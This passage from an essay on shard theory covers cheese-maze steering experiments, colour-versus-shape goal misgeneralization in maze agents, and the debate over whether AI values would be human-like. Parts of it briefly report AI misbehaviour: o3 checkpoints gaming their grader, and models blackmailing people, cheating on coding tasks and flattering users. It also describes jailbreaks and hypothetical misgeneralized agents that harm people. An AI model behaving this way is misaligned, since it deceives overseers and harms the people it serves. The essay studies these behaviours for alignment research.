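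Another measurement gave a less striking result. Averaged over every free square in 30 mazes, the replacement shifted the agent's action probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese location was random and 0.88% when it was the same. For 11 other randomly chosen channels, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. Turner thought the gap between 1.26% and 0.88% should have been larger if the channels depended only on the cheese. But averaging over all squares may hide the effect, because the cheese's location hardly matters in a corridor with only one sensible way to go.

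In the best-known experiment, the team set a single activation in channel 55 to 5.5, about nine times its usual value at the cheese. The agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that matched the edited position. The edit worked best near the route from the start to the top-right corner. Elsewhere, the agent sometimes ignored the edit, much as it sometimes ignores real cheese.

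To compare methods of steering, Mini and colleagues calculated a score for each target square:

$$P_{\text{path}}=\left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

The product is the probability that the agent takes the shortest route to the square, which is $t$ steps long, without a wrong move or pause. Taking the $t$-th root gives an average probability per step, so distant squares don't score badly just for being distant. In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, editing channel 55 alone gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695.

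These scores are per-step averages, not success rates. If a square ten steps away had a score of 0.647, the agent would go straight there only about 1.3% of the time, although it could also arrive by a less direct route. Putting real cheese on the target square gave higher scores than either edit, which suggests that the network has other ways of tracking cheese that the team didn't find.

### Subtracting the cheese and adding the corner

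The team also edited all 32,768 activations at this layer together. They ran the network twice on the same maze with the agent at the start, once with cheese and once without, and took the difference:

$$v_{\text{cheese}}=A(\text{maze with cheese})-A(\text{maze without cheese})$$

Here $A$ is the full list of activations. The team called $v_{\text{cheese}}$ the *cheese vector* and subtracted it at every later step. Over 100 mazes, the median probability of turning toward the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03. The agent still navigated competently, but now mostly toward the top right. Adding random numbers of similar size to the activations instead made the agent's movements somewhat incoherent, so the effect wasn't just a result of disturbing the network.

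Turner later made a *top-right vector* in a similar way. Grietzer had noticed that the agent was more strongly attracted to the top-right corner when an open path led all the way to it. Turner opened such a path in a maze and subtracted the original maze's activations from the altered maze's. When he added this difference to the network's activations as the agent moved through the original maze, the agent headed for the corner more often. In the maze where it had previously settled too low, it now went all the way up.

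The vector from one maze often had the intended effect in another, but not always. In one case the agent went up and then right but didn't quite reach the corner, and in another a vector from a small maze sent the agent to the middle of a large one. Multiplying the vector by 20 ruined the agent's behavior.

When Turner subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time, he got both effects. This suggests that the network's responses to cheese and to the corner are at least partly separate, as shard theory would predict. But *adding* the cheese vector didn't make the agent seek cheese more, and subtracting the top-right vector didn't make it avoid the corner. If each vector controlled the strength of a desire, adding it and subtracting it should have had opposite effects. In the earlier toy example, lowering the corner weight would make the agent choose the cheese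 more often.

### A motive or a belief?

One reader of the team's first account asked why channel 55 should count as part of the agent's motivation. When someone moves the cheese, the agent's belief about where the cheese is ought to change, rather than its motivation. If someone tricks you into believing that your office has moved across town, you will travel across town, but your reasons for going to work will be the same.

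Turner replied that by "cheese-seeking motivation" he meant all the computations that pull the agent toward a target that normally coincides with the cheese. Under that definition, changing where the agent takes the cheese to be is one way to redirect the motivation. He added that any motivation will stop looking like one once we take it apart, because it must consist of simple operations that aren't motivations themselves. Grietzer argued more specifically that different channels seem to start cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions, which a plain record of the cheese's location wouldn't do. For example, editing channel 42 affects the agent only in certain parts of the maze.

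Most of the evidence favors the reader's interpretation of the channels and the cheese vector. A cheese vector works in a second maze only if the cheese there is within about two squares of where it was in the first maze, which makes sense if subtracting the vector acts as a signal that there is no cheese at that spot. Adding it would then do nothing, because the network has already detected the cheese. Subtracting the vector had exactly the same effect as removing the cheese in several mazes, but not in all of them, so this can't be the whole explanation.

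By Pope and Turner's definition, the 11 channels are at most part of a cheese-shard. The rest would be whatever later layers do to turn "cheese here" into steps in that direction, which the team said they didn't yet understand. The maze makes it hard to separate a belief about where the cheese is from a motive to reach it, because the agent uses the cheese's location only to go there. One test would be to train the agent further to *avoid* cheese in mazes with blue walls. If channel 55 still marked the cheese while the agent kept away from it, we could conclude that the channel carries a belief and that the motive lies in later layers.

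The reader and Turner did agree that changing a clever agent's beliefs is an unreliable way to control it, because the agent might respond to a false belief with a plan nobody expected.

### Did training reward going to the corner?

Turner argues that training rewarded "get the cheese" more than "go to the corner", so equal reward doesn't explain why the network learned some of each. Going to the corner was a useful start, but the cheese could be on any free square in a 5-by-5 region, so an agent that stopped at the corner square would often have missed it. He concludes that the network learned influences that don't each maximize reward on their own, contrary to the idea that training selects a goal from among those that would have earned full reward.

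One network was trained with the cheese always on the top-right square, so going to that square earned full reward every time. It learned to go there and never went out of its way for cheese. The network trained with a 2-by-2 region seldom did. As the region grew, knowing where the corner was became less useful, and agents had more to gain from looking for the cheese. Even so, Turner found a few recordings in which the agent trained with a 15-by-15 region didn't go to the cheese.

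One forecaster expected the agent to go to the top-right region of a large maze first and only then look for the cheese. This suggests a reply to Turner, that the agent may have learned the single rule "go to the region, then find the cheese", which would have earned full reward in training. The agent doesn't follow this rule strictly, since it often takes cheese well outside the region. The forecaster had allowed for this by suggesting that being close to cheese might also start the search. With this addition, the rule comes close to a description of two shards with different triggers.

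Turner's point also doesn't show that agents acquire goals unrelated to reward. On nearly every training run, the agent had to move up and to the right before it could eat, and the updates would have strengthened those moves. Being near the corner was correlated with reward, even though the agent wasn't rewarded for being there.

### Two shards, or one policy that generalizes unevenly?

One could explain the agent's behavior without shards. The network learned to find cheese in one part of the maze, and it gets worse at this as the situation becomes less like training. When it fails to respond to the cheese, it goes in the direction it usually went.

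The network's structure partly supports this explanation. Each convolutional layer passes information only a short distance. At the layer the team studied, cheese in the middle of the picture can affect at most 100 of the 256 positions in a channel, and cheese in a corner only 25. An agent with one goal and a limited range could therefore behave much like an agent with two goals. A limited range doesn't easily explain why cheese near the top right attracts the agent more than equally close cheese near the start, since convolutional layers apply the same filters everywhere. But the final layers aren't convolutional, so they could have learned to respond to cheese in some places and not in others.

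The LessWrong commenter who offered the bet about Dreamer also argued that the maze network was too weak to show how capable agents make decisions. He thought "it seeks cheese" would become the simpler and more accurate description as agents improved. Turner replied that this network got the cheese nearly every time in training, and that Langosco and colleagues had trained a version with a quarter as many channels per layer that did equally well. The commenter then attributed more of the network's behavior to the narrow range of training mazes. He predicted that an agent trained with cheese in both the top-right and bottom-right regions would find it in well over 69% of test mazes. Turner tentatively expected that when such an agent missed the cheese, it would have gone far to the right and ended up either high or low.

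Both predictions could come true, which would leave the argument unsettled. Turner also agreed that spreading the cheese over 25 random squares in training might well produce an agent that seeks cheese almost everywhere. Shard theorists would describe this as a cheese-shard that is active in more situations, while their critics would call it better generalization.

The two explanations make more clearly different predictions about a single journey. Suppose the agent leaves a fork in the direction of the corner, and we place it a few squares closer to the cheese. If separate shards compete for control, as in the toy example, the agent could turn back even when the extra steps weren't worth it by its own earlier standard, whereas an agent with a fixed ranking of outcomes wouldn't. The team weakly suspected that the agent was inconsistent in this way, but pointed out that statistics on decision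 squares can't establish it because they cover only one choice per maze. *Exploring shard like behavior* uses the same network to look for a definition of shards in terms of the network's mechanisms, and focuses on the claim that context activates shards.

When the agent stopped short of the corner, the team concluded that it had more than two shards. To make that claim testable, they would have to say what the additional shard responds to and predict where else the agent would stop.

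### What a mouse in a maze can't show

The agent's values are recognizable mainly because its world is so simple. A maze contains walls, open squares, a mouse and cheese, and the experimenters who designed it could list nearly everything the agent might come to value. Even so, they took some time to notice that their two obvious candidates didn't fully describe the agent's values. An agent trained on millions of documents and thousands of kinds of tasks would encounter far more things that correlate with reward, and many might have no everyday name.

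The network also can't reason about its values. It has no memory of turning toward the cheese a moment ago, so it can't notice that it keeps changing direction or decide to be more consistent. Turner thinks a search through possible plans would be very awkward to represent in a deep convolutional network. We therefore can't tell from this network whether an agent that plans would keep its influences separate. Repeating the experiments on the other maze networks doesn't help, because they all have the same design and learned the same task.

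The network's habit of going to the corner where the cheese used to be is like a person's habit of reaching for a light switch where it was in their old house. This similarity doesn't show whether an AI would care about the things people care about. The network has no language and is alone in its mazes, so it could never have learned to want praise, resent a rival or keep a promise. Its lack of such values is therefore no evidence about agents that learn from people and work among them.

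## Can an agent's values be predicted from its training?

The list of shards for the warehouse robot was a guess, because shard theory does not predict which of the things that accompanied reward the robot would come to value. The engineers can recognize those values only after the robot acts on them. Once it has blocked a fire exit, they can identify the value responsible and trace it back to the simulation. This helps them repair the robot, but it comes too late to help them decide whether to put it in a hospital.

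### The hope of choosing an agent's values

Some shard theorists hope to choose an agent's values as well as predict them. *The Shard Theory Alignment Scheme*, an essay from a team working on the theory, proposes first mastering how trained systems form values. Researchers would then use that knowledge, and tools for inspecting a model's reasoning, to give a powerful language model a value of their choice. The essay's author admits that this is "easier said than done". The examples given are niceness, libertarianism and *corrigibility*, a willingness to let people correct or modify the system.

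Chan identifies two claims behind this hope. The first is that researchers can reliably map descriptions of training to final values, and can invert that map to design a *reward schedule*, a sequence of situations and rewards, that produces the values they want. The second is that the network's architecture matters little, so a large enough transformer (the design behind most language models) and a large enough convolutional network should end up with similar values if they get the same data in the same order. Chan says that shard theorists make this second claim only sometimes, and that it is very controversial. Many researchers think networks need the right built-in assumptions to develop human-like values.

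On AXRP, Pope argues that data matters far more than architecture. He cites the finding that different image classifiers learn images in a similar order. From this he infers that training is repeatable enough for developers to build on past successes without a small change in architecture undoing them. Two studies report such a similarity. *Let's Agree to Agree* (2019) found it on many image benchmarks and one text benchmark. The order was most similar among networks with the same architecture, but it was also similar across architectures, except on some synthetic data. In *When Deep Classifiers Agree*, Pliushch, Mundt and colleagues (2021) studied four image datasets and found that the order followed statistical properties of the images. It did not seem to depend on the architecture, the training settings or even the labels.

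However, two networks can learn to get examples right in the same order while using different features of them, and an agent's values depend on which features it used. Similarly, two students might master the same multiple-choice exercises in the same order, one by understanding the subject and the other by noticing that the longest answer is usually correct. Their marks would differ only when the answers were all the same length.

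Pope also describes an experiment with a network that had learned to sort points by whether they lay inside a circle. After training, most small changes to its weights would have altered the circle's radius instead of making an exception for a single point. He infers that data largely determines how a network generalizes. Even if he is right, when two features always occur together, like the lamp and the door in the warehouse simulation, data can't determine which one a network learns.

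Pope's best evidence that training outcomes can be predicted is the research on classifying pairs of sentences. He says researchers could predict from the type of training data whether a model would use its concept of logical implication or just count shared words. This is close to what the engineers need, although the task was classification and the researchers had already narrowed the possibilities to a few known features.

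### The same training, different results

Learning is *path-dependent* if early accidents affect where it ends up. Chan gives an extreme example of an agent that estimates what each action will earn, starts with estimates that are too low, and always takes the action with the highest estimate. Suppose there is 1 point behind door A and 10 behind door B, and both estimates start at 0. After opening a door, the agent updates its estimate $Q$ for that door using the reward $r$ it received:

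$$Q\leftarrow Q+\alpha(r-Q)$$

If the agent happens to open door A first and the learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.5, its estimate for A rises to 0.5. Its estimate for door B is still 0, so it keeps opening door A and never learns about the 10 points behind door B. An engineer who knew only what was behind the doors couldn't have predicted this.

Chan thinks that existing techniques, such as imitating people or training on large amounts of data beforehand, will prevent many of these traps. He also expects varied training and testing to remove most idiosyncratic values, unless the agent hides them. But chance affects more ordinary training too. Chan cites McCoy and colleagues, who repeatedly trained the same language model, BERT, on a new task. They varied only the order of the data and the *random seed*, the number from which a program generates its random choices. The resulting models generalized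 differently, so a forecast based only on the content of the data would have missed some of what determined how each model generalized.

Chan lists strong path dependence among shard theory's claims, but Pope says that deep learning isn't very "order dependent". They may be describing different things, since networks could learn easy examples before hard ones in every run and still settle on different features by chance. The plan of choosing an agent's values can work only if the reward schedule affects those values strongly and chance affects them little.

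Chan's own example of the effect of chance is a simple task that Neel Nanda had studied, adding two numbers $a$ and $b$ modulo a fixed number $p$, much as one adds hours on a clock. The trained network turns each number into angles and scores each possible answer $c$ roughly as follows:

$$\text{score}(c)\propto\sum_{k}\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{p}(a+b-c)\right)$$

Each $k$ is a frequency. All the cosines peak at the correct answer, so adding several together makes that answer stand out. Many different sets of frequencies will work. Chan found that small transformers used three to five frequencies, and that both the number and the choice changed with the random seed. The order of the data can't explain this variation, because every update used the entire dataset. The number also depended on the architecture, with a simpler kind of network using up to 50 frequencies.

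But a network that adds correctly gives the same answers whichever frequencies it uses. Chan's example therefore shows only that the seed can change how a network does a task. To show that the seed can also change what an agent pursues, we need agents that behave alike in training and then make different choices.

### A thousand agents and a yellow line

Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line in randomly generated mazes, then replaced the line with a yellow gem and a red line. The agents generally went to the gem, and this happened with several seeds. They seemed to have learned to pursue color rather than shape.

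Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, investigated this by training more than 1,000 agents. They first noticed that, in the original test, shrinking the picture to the size the agent receives made the line disappear about half the time but the gem only about 20% of the time. So they built a simpler version with 5-by-5 mazes, no dead ends and objects in pure colors. Training an agent now took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours.

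In each experiment they trained at least 100 agents identically except for the random seed, then tested them on the same 1,000 new mazes. They also measured how long each agent took, to distinguish agents with different preferences from agents that were lost. A trained agent reached an object in about 4 steps on average, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random. Even an agent that wants only one object will sometimes step on the other along the way. In a test with an invisible second object, this happened about 20% of the time, so they counted choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference for it.

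The proposed explanation depends on how a computer stores pictures. A digital image consists of three grids of numbers, called *channels*, that record how much red, green and blue light is at each point. Yellow is bright in the red and green channels and dark in the blue one. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line using the red channel, the green channel or both. If it uses only the green channel, it can't distinguish a green line from a yellow one.

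| Training object and background | Choice in the test | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line, textured | Red line or yellow gem | Most strongly preferred the gem, and several had no preference |
| Yellow line, textured | Green line or yellow gem | Many preferred the line, others the gem |
| Yellow line, textured | Blue line or yellow gem | Some became much worse at reaching either object |
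| Yellow line, black | Red line or green line | Roughly even split, with many showing no strong preference |
| Red line, black | Yellow line or red gem | Roughly even split |

The first test alone suggests that the agents cared about color, but the second suggests that many of them cared about shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think the two results differ because the background textures aren't equally bright in all three color channels. When they made the background black, the results with red and green lines became much more alike.

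On a black background, a red line is invisible in the green channel. An agent that relied on the green channel should prefer both a green line and a yellow gem to a red line. Across 100 agents, the preference for the green line accounted for 56% of the variation in the preference for the yellow gem. This is good evidence that channels matter, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected a stronger relationship. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may also have learned something about shape.

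The seed determined both the network's initial weights and the mazes it trained on, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed to an agent's preference. Developers could record both, but nobody knows how to work out the preference from them without running the training.

Some agents were also very unusual. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. If that rate holds, a developer who trains ten copies has about a 2% chance of seeing such an agent, and would need to train about 1,500 to have a 95% chance. Another agent, rewarded only for reaching a red line, competently pursued a blue line when offered a blue and a green one.

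Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge that these mazes may be too simple for agents to form concepts like those of larger systems. Repeating the experiment on the most advanced AI models would be too expensive. Still, the warehouse robot's camera also records three color channels. If the company trains two copies that deliver every parcel correctly in the simulation, one might take its parcels to a green exit sign in the hospital and the other to a red alarm light. The engineers could trace both values to the yellow lamp afterward, but they probably would not have included "bright in the green channel" in a list of things the robot might value.

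### Which curriculum, and how would anyone know?

Thomas Kwa's *Failure modes in a shard theory alignment plan* lists the conditions that must hold for developers to choose an agent's values. The map from reward schedules to behavior must not be "hopelessly complicated", and developers must have the data and tools to invert it. The relationships they find in today's agents must also hold for more powerful agents and different training settings. Kwa argues that shard theory still faces the old problem of telling apart goals that fit the training equally well, so rewarding good behavior won't be enough. He thinks developers will also need to see how the agent reaches its decisions, or give feedback on that process.

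Kwa also suggests that path dependence could be useful. If an agent's values depended only on which behavior earned the most reward, the best developers could do would be to reward exactly what they wanted. Developers have more ways to influence those values if the order and timing of the agent's experiences also matter, but they can use these only if they know what effect each one has.

Charlie Steiner, in an essay first titled *Shard theory alignment requires magic*, asks how developers would choose the training curriculum. By "magic" he means steps nobody yet knows how to carry out, and he later changed the title to say that the plan has important "free parameters". If the training environments are too simple, the agent can succeed with rules that don't involve people. If they become difficult too quickly, it may learn crude rules that are only slightly better than nothing. He compares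 this to teaching someone chess by having them play Stockfish, a very strong chess program, and rewarding each captured piece. The student would learn to trade pieces but not to win. Developers would also have to decide which people the agent should learn to help and how to reward its choices in ethical dilemmas.

Turner replied that value formation might be robust enough for the obvious ways of training an agent to work, even if nobody can be confident of this beforehand. Steiner asked how anyone would learn that it was robust. He added that a process is robust only to particular kinds of variation, and that the kinds developers think of depend on the concepts they use. The color experiments support him on this point, since a developer who thought in terms of color and shape might vary both and never consider the camera's channels.

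Another commenter thought the details of the curriculum mattered less, because almost any human-friendly values would keep an AI from killing everyone. If so, forecasting would be easier, since developers would only need to know that an agent's values fell within a broad acceptable range, though they would still have to worry about rare agents outside it. Steiner and Turner had both suggested studying the problem in moderately complex games, by varying the curriculum and trying to predict how agents generalize.

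### Explaining a value and predicting it

In a footnote, Kwa explains why he cares about animal suffering. Caring about it is high status in his culture, and he noticed that animal suffering resembles human suffering, which he already cared about. He also went vegan for a month and decided his moral intuitions were better when he no longer associated animals with food. This explanation is believable, but many people have similar experiences and go on eating meat. Someone who knew Kwa's circumstances in advance couldn't have confidently predicted his values.

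With enough detail about an agent's past, we can usually find something that would explain a value it turned out to have. A prediction is harder because it has to rule out other outcomes before anyone sees the result. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had an explanation that worked fairly well for agents trained on a yellow line. It led them to expect no misgeneralization in agents trained on a red line against a black background, because a red line is visible in only one color channel. Instead, the agents split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they don't know why.

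More modest predictions can succeed. After training 100 agents, a developer can estimate how many of the next 100 will prefer the green line, though not which ones. Some tendencies also recur across agents. For example, the 13 maze networks were all less likely to take cheese the farther it was from the top-right corner. Once an agent exists, a developer can use some of its choices to predict others, as Brown and Young did with pairs of objects. For a developer about to release that agent, this may be more useful than a theory of how its values formed, provided the tests include whatever will be different after release.

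None of these predictions requires shard theory, because they rely on the behavior of already trained agents. To test whether the theory adds anything, experimenters could give shard theorists the rewards, the training mazes in order, and the images as the agent would receive them. The theorists would then forecast the choices of agents that nobody had trained yet. Their forecasts would have to be more accurate than assuming that each new agent will do what most earlier agents did.

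## Would learning from human data make misaligned values human-like?

An agent's training data may narrow the range of values it could acquire, even if nobody can say which ones it will. People wrote most of the text that language models learn from. In 2023 Pope argued that this text, together with the way AI systems learn, will make AI minds "more similar to humans than you'd expect". He was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who has long warned that advanced AI would probably kill everyone.

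Yudkowsky told a podcast audience to imagine the space of possible minds as a giant sphere, with all of humanity in one tiny corner. He compared people to cars of the same make and model, painted slightly different colors. If an AI's mind could be anywhere in the sphere, it would almost certainly be far from ours and want things no person wants.

### How many kinds of mind can people build?

Pope objects that most of the sphere is empty. Nearly every random arrangement of pixels looks like static, for example, and only a tiny fraction look like photographs. Pope expects the same of minds, with the workable ones lying along thin, tangled strands. He also thinks we should consider only the minds that people could build in the near future, and he gives three reasons why these don't vary much.

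One reason is that few learning processes work well. Pope lists eleven unusual methods that researchers have tried, such as letting networks edit their own weights, and says most of them don't work very well. The leading AI systems and the brain both use a lot of prediction to build a world model and relatively little reinforcement learning to direct it. AI researchers mostly weren't trying to copy the brain, so Pope infers that they and evolution reached similar solutions because there aren't many to find. One reader replied that neural networks didn't work well either until computers were powerful enough, so some of the rejected methods may yet succeed.

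The second reason is that the data come mostly from people, and Pope thinks data shape a mind more than the details of its design do. He points out that the transformer, which researchers developed for language, can also learn to recognize images, process audio and play games with almost no changes. Another reader objected that his own early experiences were much the same as a genius's, so data can't explain the difference between them.

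Finally, Pope says that once developers have chosen a learning process and a body of data, not much else can vary. He bases this on two results about neural networks.

### Relative representations and tiny subspaces

Inside a network, each input becomes a long list of numbers. Two networks that start from different random weights will produce different lists for the same picture, which makes them hard to compare. Work on *relative representations* gets around this by describing each input by its similarity to a set of reference inputs, called anchors:

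$$r(x)=\big(\cos(e_x,e_{a_1}),\ \dots,\ \cos(e_x,e_{a_m})\big)$$

Here $e_x$ is the network's list for input $x$, and $e_{a_1}$ to $e_{a_m}$ are its lists for the anchors. The cosine measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. If one network's lists are rotated versions of another's, all the cosines are the same. Two maps of a town may likewise give different grid references for the church but show it at the same distance from the station and the school. Researchers found that they could join the first part of one network to the last part of another without retraining, provided both networks had learned to use these relative descriptions.

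The other result concerns how freely a network's weights need to move during training. Researchers trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million weights by adjusting only 40 numbers:

$$\theta=\theta_0+\sum_{i=1}^{40} z_i\,p_i$$

The starting weights $\theta_0$ and the 40 directions $p_i$ stay fixed, and training changes only the amounts $z_i$, so this method can produce only a 40-dimensional set of networks. Pope acknowledges that ordinary training is much less restricted, but he still expects it to produce networks in only a tiny part of the full space.

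The subspace result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the researchers took the 40 directions from one ordinary training run. Another run might need a different 40, so the result doesn't show how much networks from different runs can vary.

Showing that minds vary along only a few dimensions wouldn't settle the dispute with Yudkowsky. One reader noted that if minds varied in 40 ways and all humans were alike in 37 of them, humans would still occupy a tiny corner of the space of possible minds. Pope replied that he meant a network's design contributes little compared with its data, and that developers had already come surprisingly close to human-like behavior by training on human-like data.

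### Do similar representations mean similar values?

Two agents can represent the world identically and want different things from it. Suppose two copies of the care-home agent have the same internal representations of a resident, including whether he is comfortable and whether he is quiet. One copy bases its decisions only on whether he is comfortable, and the other only on whether he is quiet. Comfortable residents were always quiet in training, so the copies behave identically until a resident lies silently in pain. Then the first copy calls a nurse and the second leaves him alone.

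The difference between an agent that seeks other people's pain and one that avoids it might also be as small as the sign of one number. On AXRP, Pope describes how researchers can train a small classifier to read positive or negative sentiment from a language model's activations, then adjust those activations so that the model writes more positively. In the work he had in mind, the classifier learned from only 200 examples. Pushing the activations the other way should make the same model write more negatively without changing what it has learned about cheerfulness.

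Pope also cites comparisons between language models and the human brain. Researchers recorded brain activity while people processed text, and found that a linear formula could predict much of it from a language model's activations on the same text. The formula did much better with a trained model than with an untrained one. In one study, the match improved when the model had learned to predict several words ahead instead of one. This is mainly evidence of a shared understanding of language rather than shared values, since two people can understand a speech in much the same way even if one loves it and the other hates it.

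Similar representations could still make an AI's values easier to recognize. An agent can't form a shard around kindness or revenge without having that concept, and a network that learned from human writing will have both concepts. Its values are therefore more likely to be about things people have words for. This isn't enough to support Pope's argument, because people can recognize a value they don't share.

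Pope gives more direct evidence about values when he says that blind people have much the same moral values as sighted people. They learn from very different data, and evolution probably never adapted human learning to blindness. He says that people who have had only one hemisphere of the brain since soon after birth also behave much like everyone else. He concludes that human values are robust to large changes in how people learn and what they learn from. However, all these people have human reward circuitry and grow up among other people, whereas an AI learns from human data under rewards that developers chose.

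### What shard theory adds

Pope separates this argument from shard theory. On AXRP, he credits shard theory only with the claim that prediction plus reinforcement learning can produce real values, and he draws the rest of his case from facts about deep learning. He adds that the influence of data doesn't by itself guarantee that AI will end up like us. Brains and neural networks learn from different data. Children, for example, aren't trained to predict the next word of academic papers.

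Whether shard theory is right is therefore a separate question from whether an AI's values would be human-like. Shard theory could be right and an AI's values could still be strange, if strange things accompanied its rewards. An AI could also pick up human values from text even if shard theory is wrong about how reinforcement works.

Still, shard theory does suggest one way human text could affect values. Reinforcement can strengthen only what an agent does, and at the start of reinforcement learning a language model mostly does what people do in its training text. If it cheats, it will probably cheat in ways people have written about. In support of this, Pope says that developers' success in giving a model a tendency roughly follows how much data demonstrates it. He was discussing a task Yudkowsky had proposed, in which an AI must copy a strawberry cell by cell. Almost nobody has demonstrated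 that task, but people demonstrate helpfulness all the time. They also demonstrate flattery and spite, so by the same reasoning a misaligned model is more likely to acquire a common human vice than a desire no one has described.

### Predicting people without wanting what they want

Yudkowsky's direct reply to Pope didn't address the range of possible minds. He said the essay was long and asked for its strongest point. Pope offered his response to a claim about whether current AI improves itself, but said he was most interested in a reply about evolution. Yudkowsky answered only the point about self-improvement, saying Pope had misunderstood him. He also objected that Pope had responded to an unrehearsed podcast instead of Yudkowsky's detailed written arguments.

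In the podcast, Yudkowsky guessed that a system trained hard to predict people might come to like tiny things that technically count as human but are much easier to predict than real people. He called this a "very unreliable wild guess". If he is right, human data could produce thoroughly alien values.

Pope replied that language models predict text without having prediction as a goal. When a prompt tells a model that it can influence its future training text, he says, the model doesn't simply choose the most predictable text. Human brains also constantly predict what they will see, he added, but nobody sits in a dark room to make this easier. A reader who had had a stroke answered that doctors had put him in a dark, predictable room, and that it was a huge relief. After Filan and another reader prompted him to reconsider, Pope conceded that he had somewhat overclaimed. If unpredictable surroundings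 often came just before something bad, he wrote, a person might start to dislike unpredictability for its own sake. Shard theory would predict this kind of value, because it depends on what accompanied reward rather than on how much predicting the brain does.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue more generally that friendly conversation is very weak evidence of what a language model wants, because its developers trained it until it talked that way. They say that many different goals could lead an AI to enjoy playing a nice character, and that most of these goals would end badly if the AI pursued them hard. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes the book's conclusion that a mature AI's preferences will be "practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

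The distinction between predicting and wanting is sound. A police negotiator may know what a kidnapper will say next without wanting a ransom. But this shows only that an AI trained to predict people *could* have alien values. To conclude that it probably will, we would need to know how likely training is to produce each possible goal, and we can't learn that by counting the goals. Pope's claims about these likelihoods may be wrong, but the number of possible goals doesn't refute them.

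Yudkowsky and Soares support their conclusion with the example of evolution, which selected our ancestors for how well they reproduced and produced people who love ice cream. Pope, like Barnett and colleagues, answers that evolution can select only genes, which contain nothing a person learns in life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every weight in a network directly. Pope adds that people who like ice cream were rewarded for eating it during their own lives, so it isn't surprising that they like it. A reader replied that the process across generations is also a kind of training, and that ancestral food couldn't train it to distinguish nourishing food from ice cream. The same problem remains whichever process we compare AI to, because training can't distinguish between things that always occur together in it.

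### Alien drives or human ones?

Barnett and colleagues, who run the company Mechanize, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares give almost no empirical evidence for alien motives. In the online appendix to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, they found six kinds of example, including models that blackmailed people, cheated on coding tasks, praised Hitler or flattered their users. Yudkowsky and Soares say a theory of alien drives predicts exactly this behavior. Barnett and colleagues answer that all of it is distinctly human.

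This answer rebuts the claim that the examples favor alien drives, but it doesn't establish that the drives are human. A model that learned from human text will tend to misbehave in human-looking ways whatever its motives are. People have also behaved in so many ways that it is hard to say which behavior would count against human drives. One behavior would count if an agent sacrificed other goals for a preference with no human precedent, for example if the care-home agent neglected residents to satisfy its liking for prime-numbered minutes.

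Yudkowsky and Soares point to behavior that looks less human. Models sometimes respond very strangely to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, and this might indicate how a smarter AI would act in unfamiliar surroundings. Barnett and colleagues reply that we have no reason to expect an adversary to choose a future AI's inputs.

They also object, more broadly, that the theory of alien motives is unfalsifiable. If friendly behavior is no evidence of friendliness, they say, we could equally suspect a colleague who brings cookies to the office of planning to poison everyone. The comparison assumes part of what is in dispute. We trust the colleague partly because we know a great deal about other people who bring cookies, and nobody has comparable experience of highly capable AI. But Barnett and colleagues are right that a theory should predict what today's models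 will do, or we can't learn anything from watching them. A commenter on a repost of their essay on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that some dangerous behavior may not appear until systems are very capable, so the case for expecting it has to rest on logic.

Barnett and colleagues also infer too much from human-likeness. They argue that if we would accept making humans superintelligent, we should accept superintelligent AI that is morally similar to humans. Another commenter called the question of alien preferences a "red herring", because a single superintelligent human would also pose a high risk of disaster, since that person would probably have some preferences that the rest of us don't share. A reader of Pope's essay raised the possibility that an AI with human-like values might be more willing to make people suffer than a paperclip maximizer, which would kill people for their atoms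 but have no interest in torturing them.

### If reinforcement learning becomes a larger share of training

Pope's comparison with the brain assumes that AI training consists mostly of prediction, with a little reinforcement learning to direct it. If the share of reinforcement learning grows, more of what an agent learns will come from its own attempts at tasks and less from what people wrote. Pope's claim that data matter more than design could still be true, but a smaller share of the data would come from humans.

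AlphaGo Zero, the extreme case, learned to play Go without any human games, which was possible because a program can score a finished game exactly. Pope points out that nobody can score a million scientific advances this way, so he expects human examples to remain hard to replace in open-ended work. Human data should therefore lose influence first in tasks such as coding, where automatic tests can supply the reward. The o3 checkpoints that increasingly sided with their grader came from this kind of training. They had learned the concept of a grader from human text, but few people care about graders so persistently.

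We could measure the change by giving several copies of one text-trained model the same reinforcement learning for different lengths of time. If copies with more training still represented people's feelings the same way but took them into account less, it would confirm that values can diverge even when representations stay similar.

More reinforcement learning would have mixed effects on Barnett and colleagues' argument. They say developers can predict what they will get because training adjusts a network directly, much as a child raised in a culture that condemns lending money at interest will reliably come to condemn it too. That reasoning doesn't depend on human text, so it should apply to any amount of reinforcement learning. But the child hears the same lesson from everyone, in words and by example, while a coding agent gets a score. The agents that learned to find a yellow line show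 that agents can learn many different things from the same score.

Yudkowsky and Soares's guess about easily predicted pseudo-people would matter less, because prediction would be a smaller part of training. Their doubts about friendly talk would still apply to what a model says about itself. But its choices during long tasks would imitate people less, so they would be better evidence of what it pursues.

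## Do human values depend on innate rewards that an AI would lack?

People are the best evidence that reinforcement learning can produce kindness and honesty, but evolution supplied the rewards they learn from. An AI's rewards will come from its developers. If human values depend heavily on rewards that only humans have, an AI could learn in much the same way as people and still develop different values.

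In shard theory, humans' innate rewards are simple. Genes supply the learning rules and some crude reward circuits, such as the sugar reward that gives rise to the juice-shard, and experience shapes a cortex that starts out mostly random. Pope and Turner reject the view that human values are "an incredibly complicated, genetically hard-coded set of drives".

### Can genes encode a fear of death?

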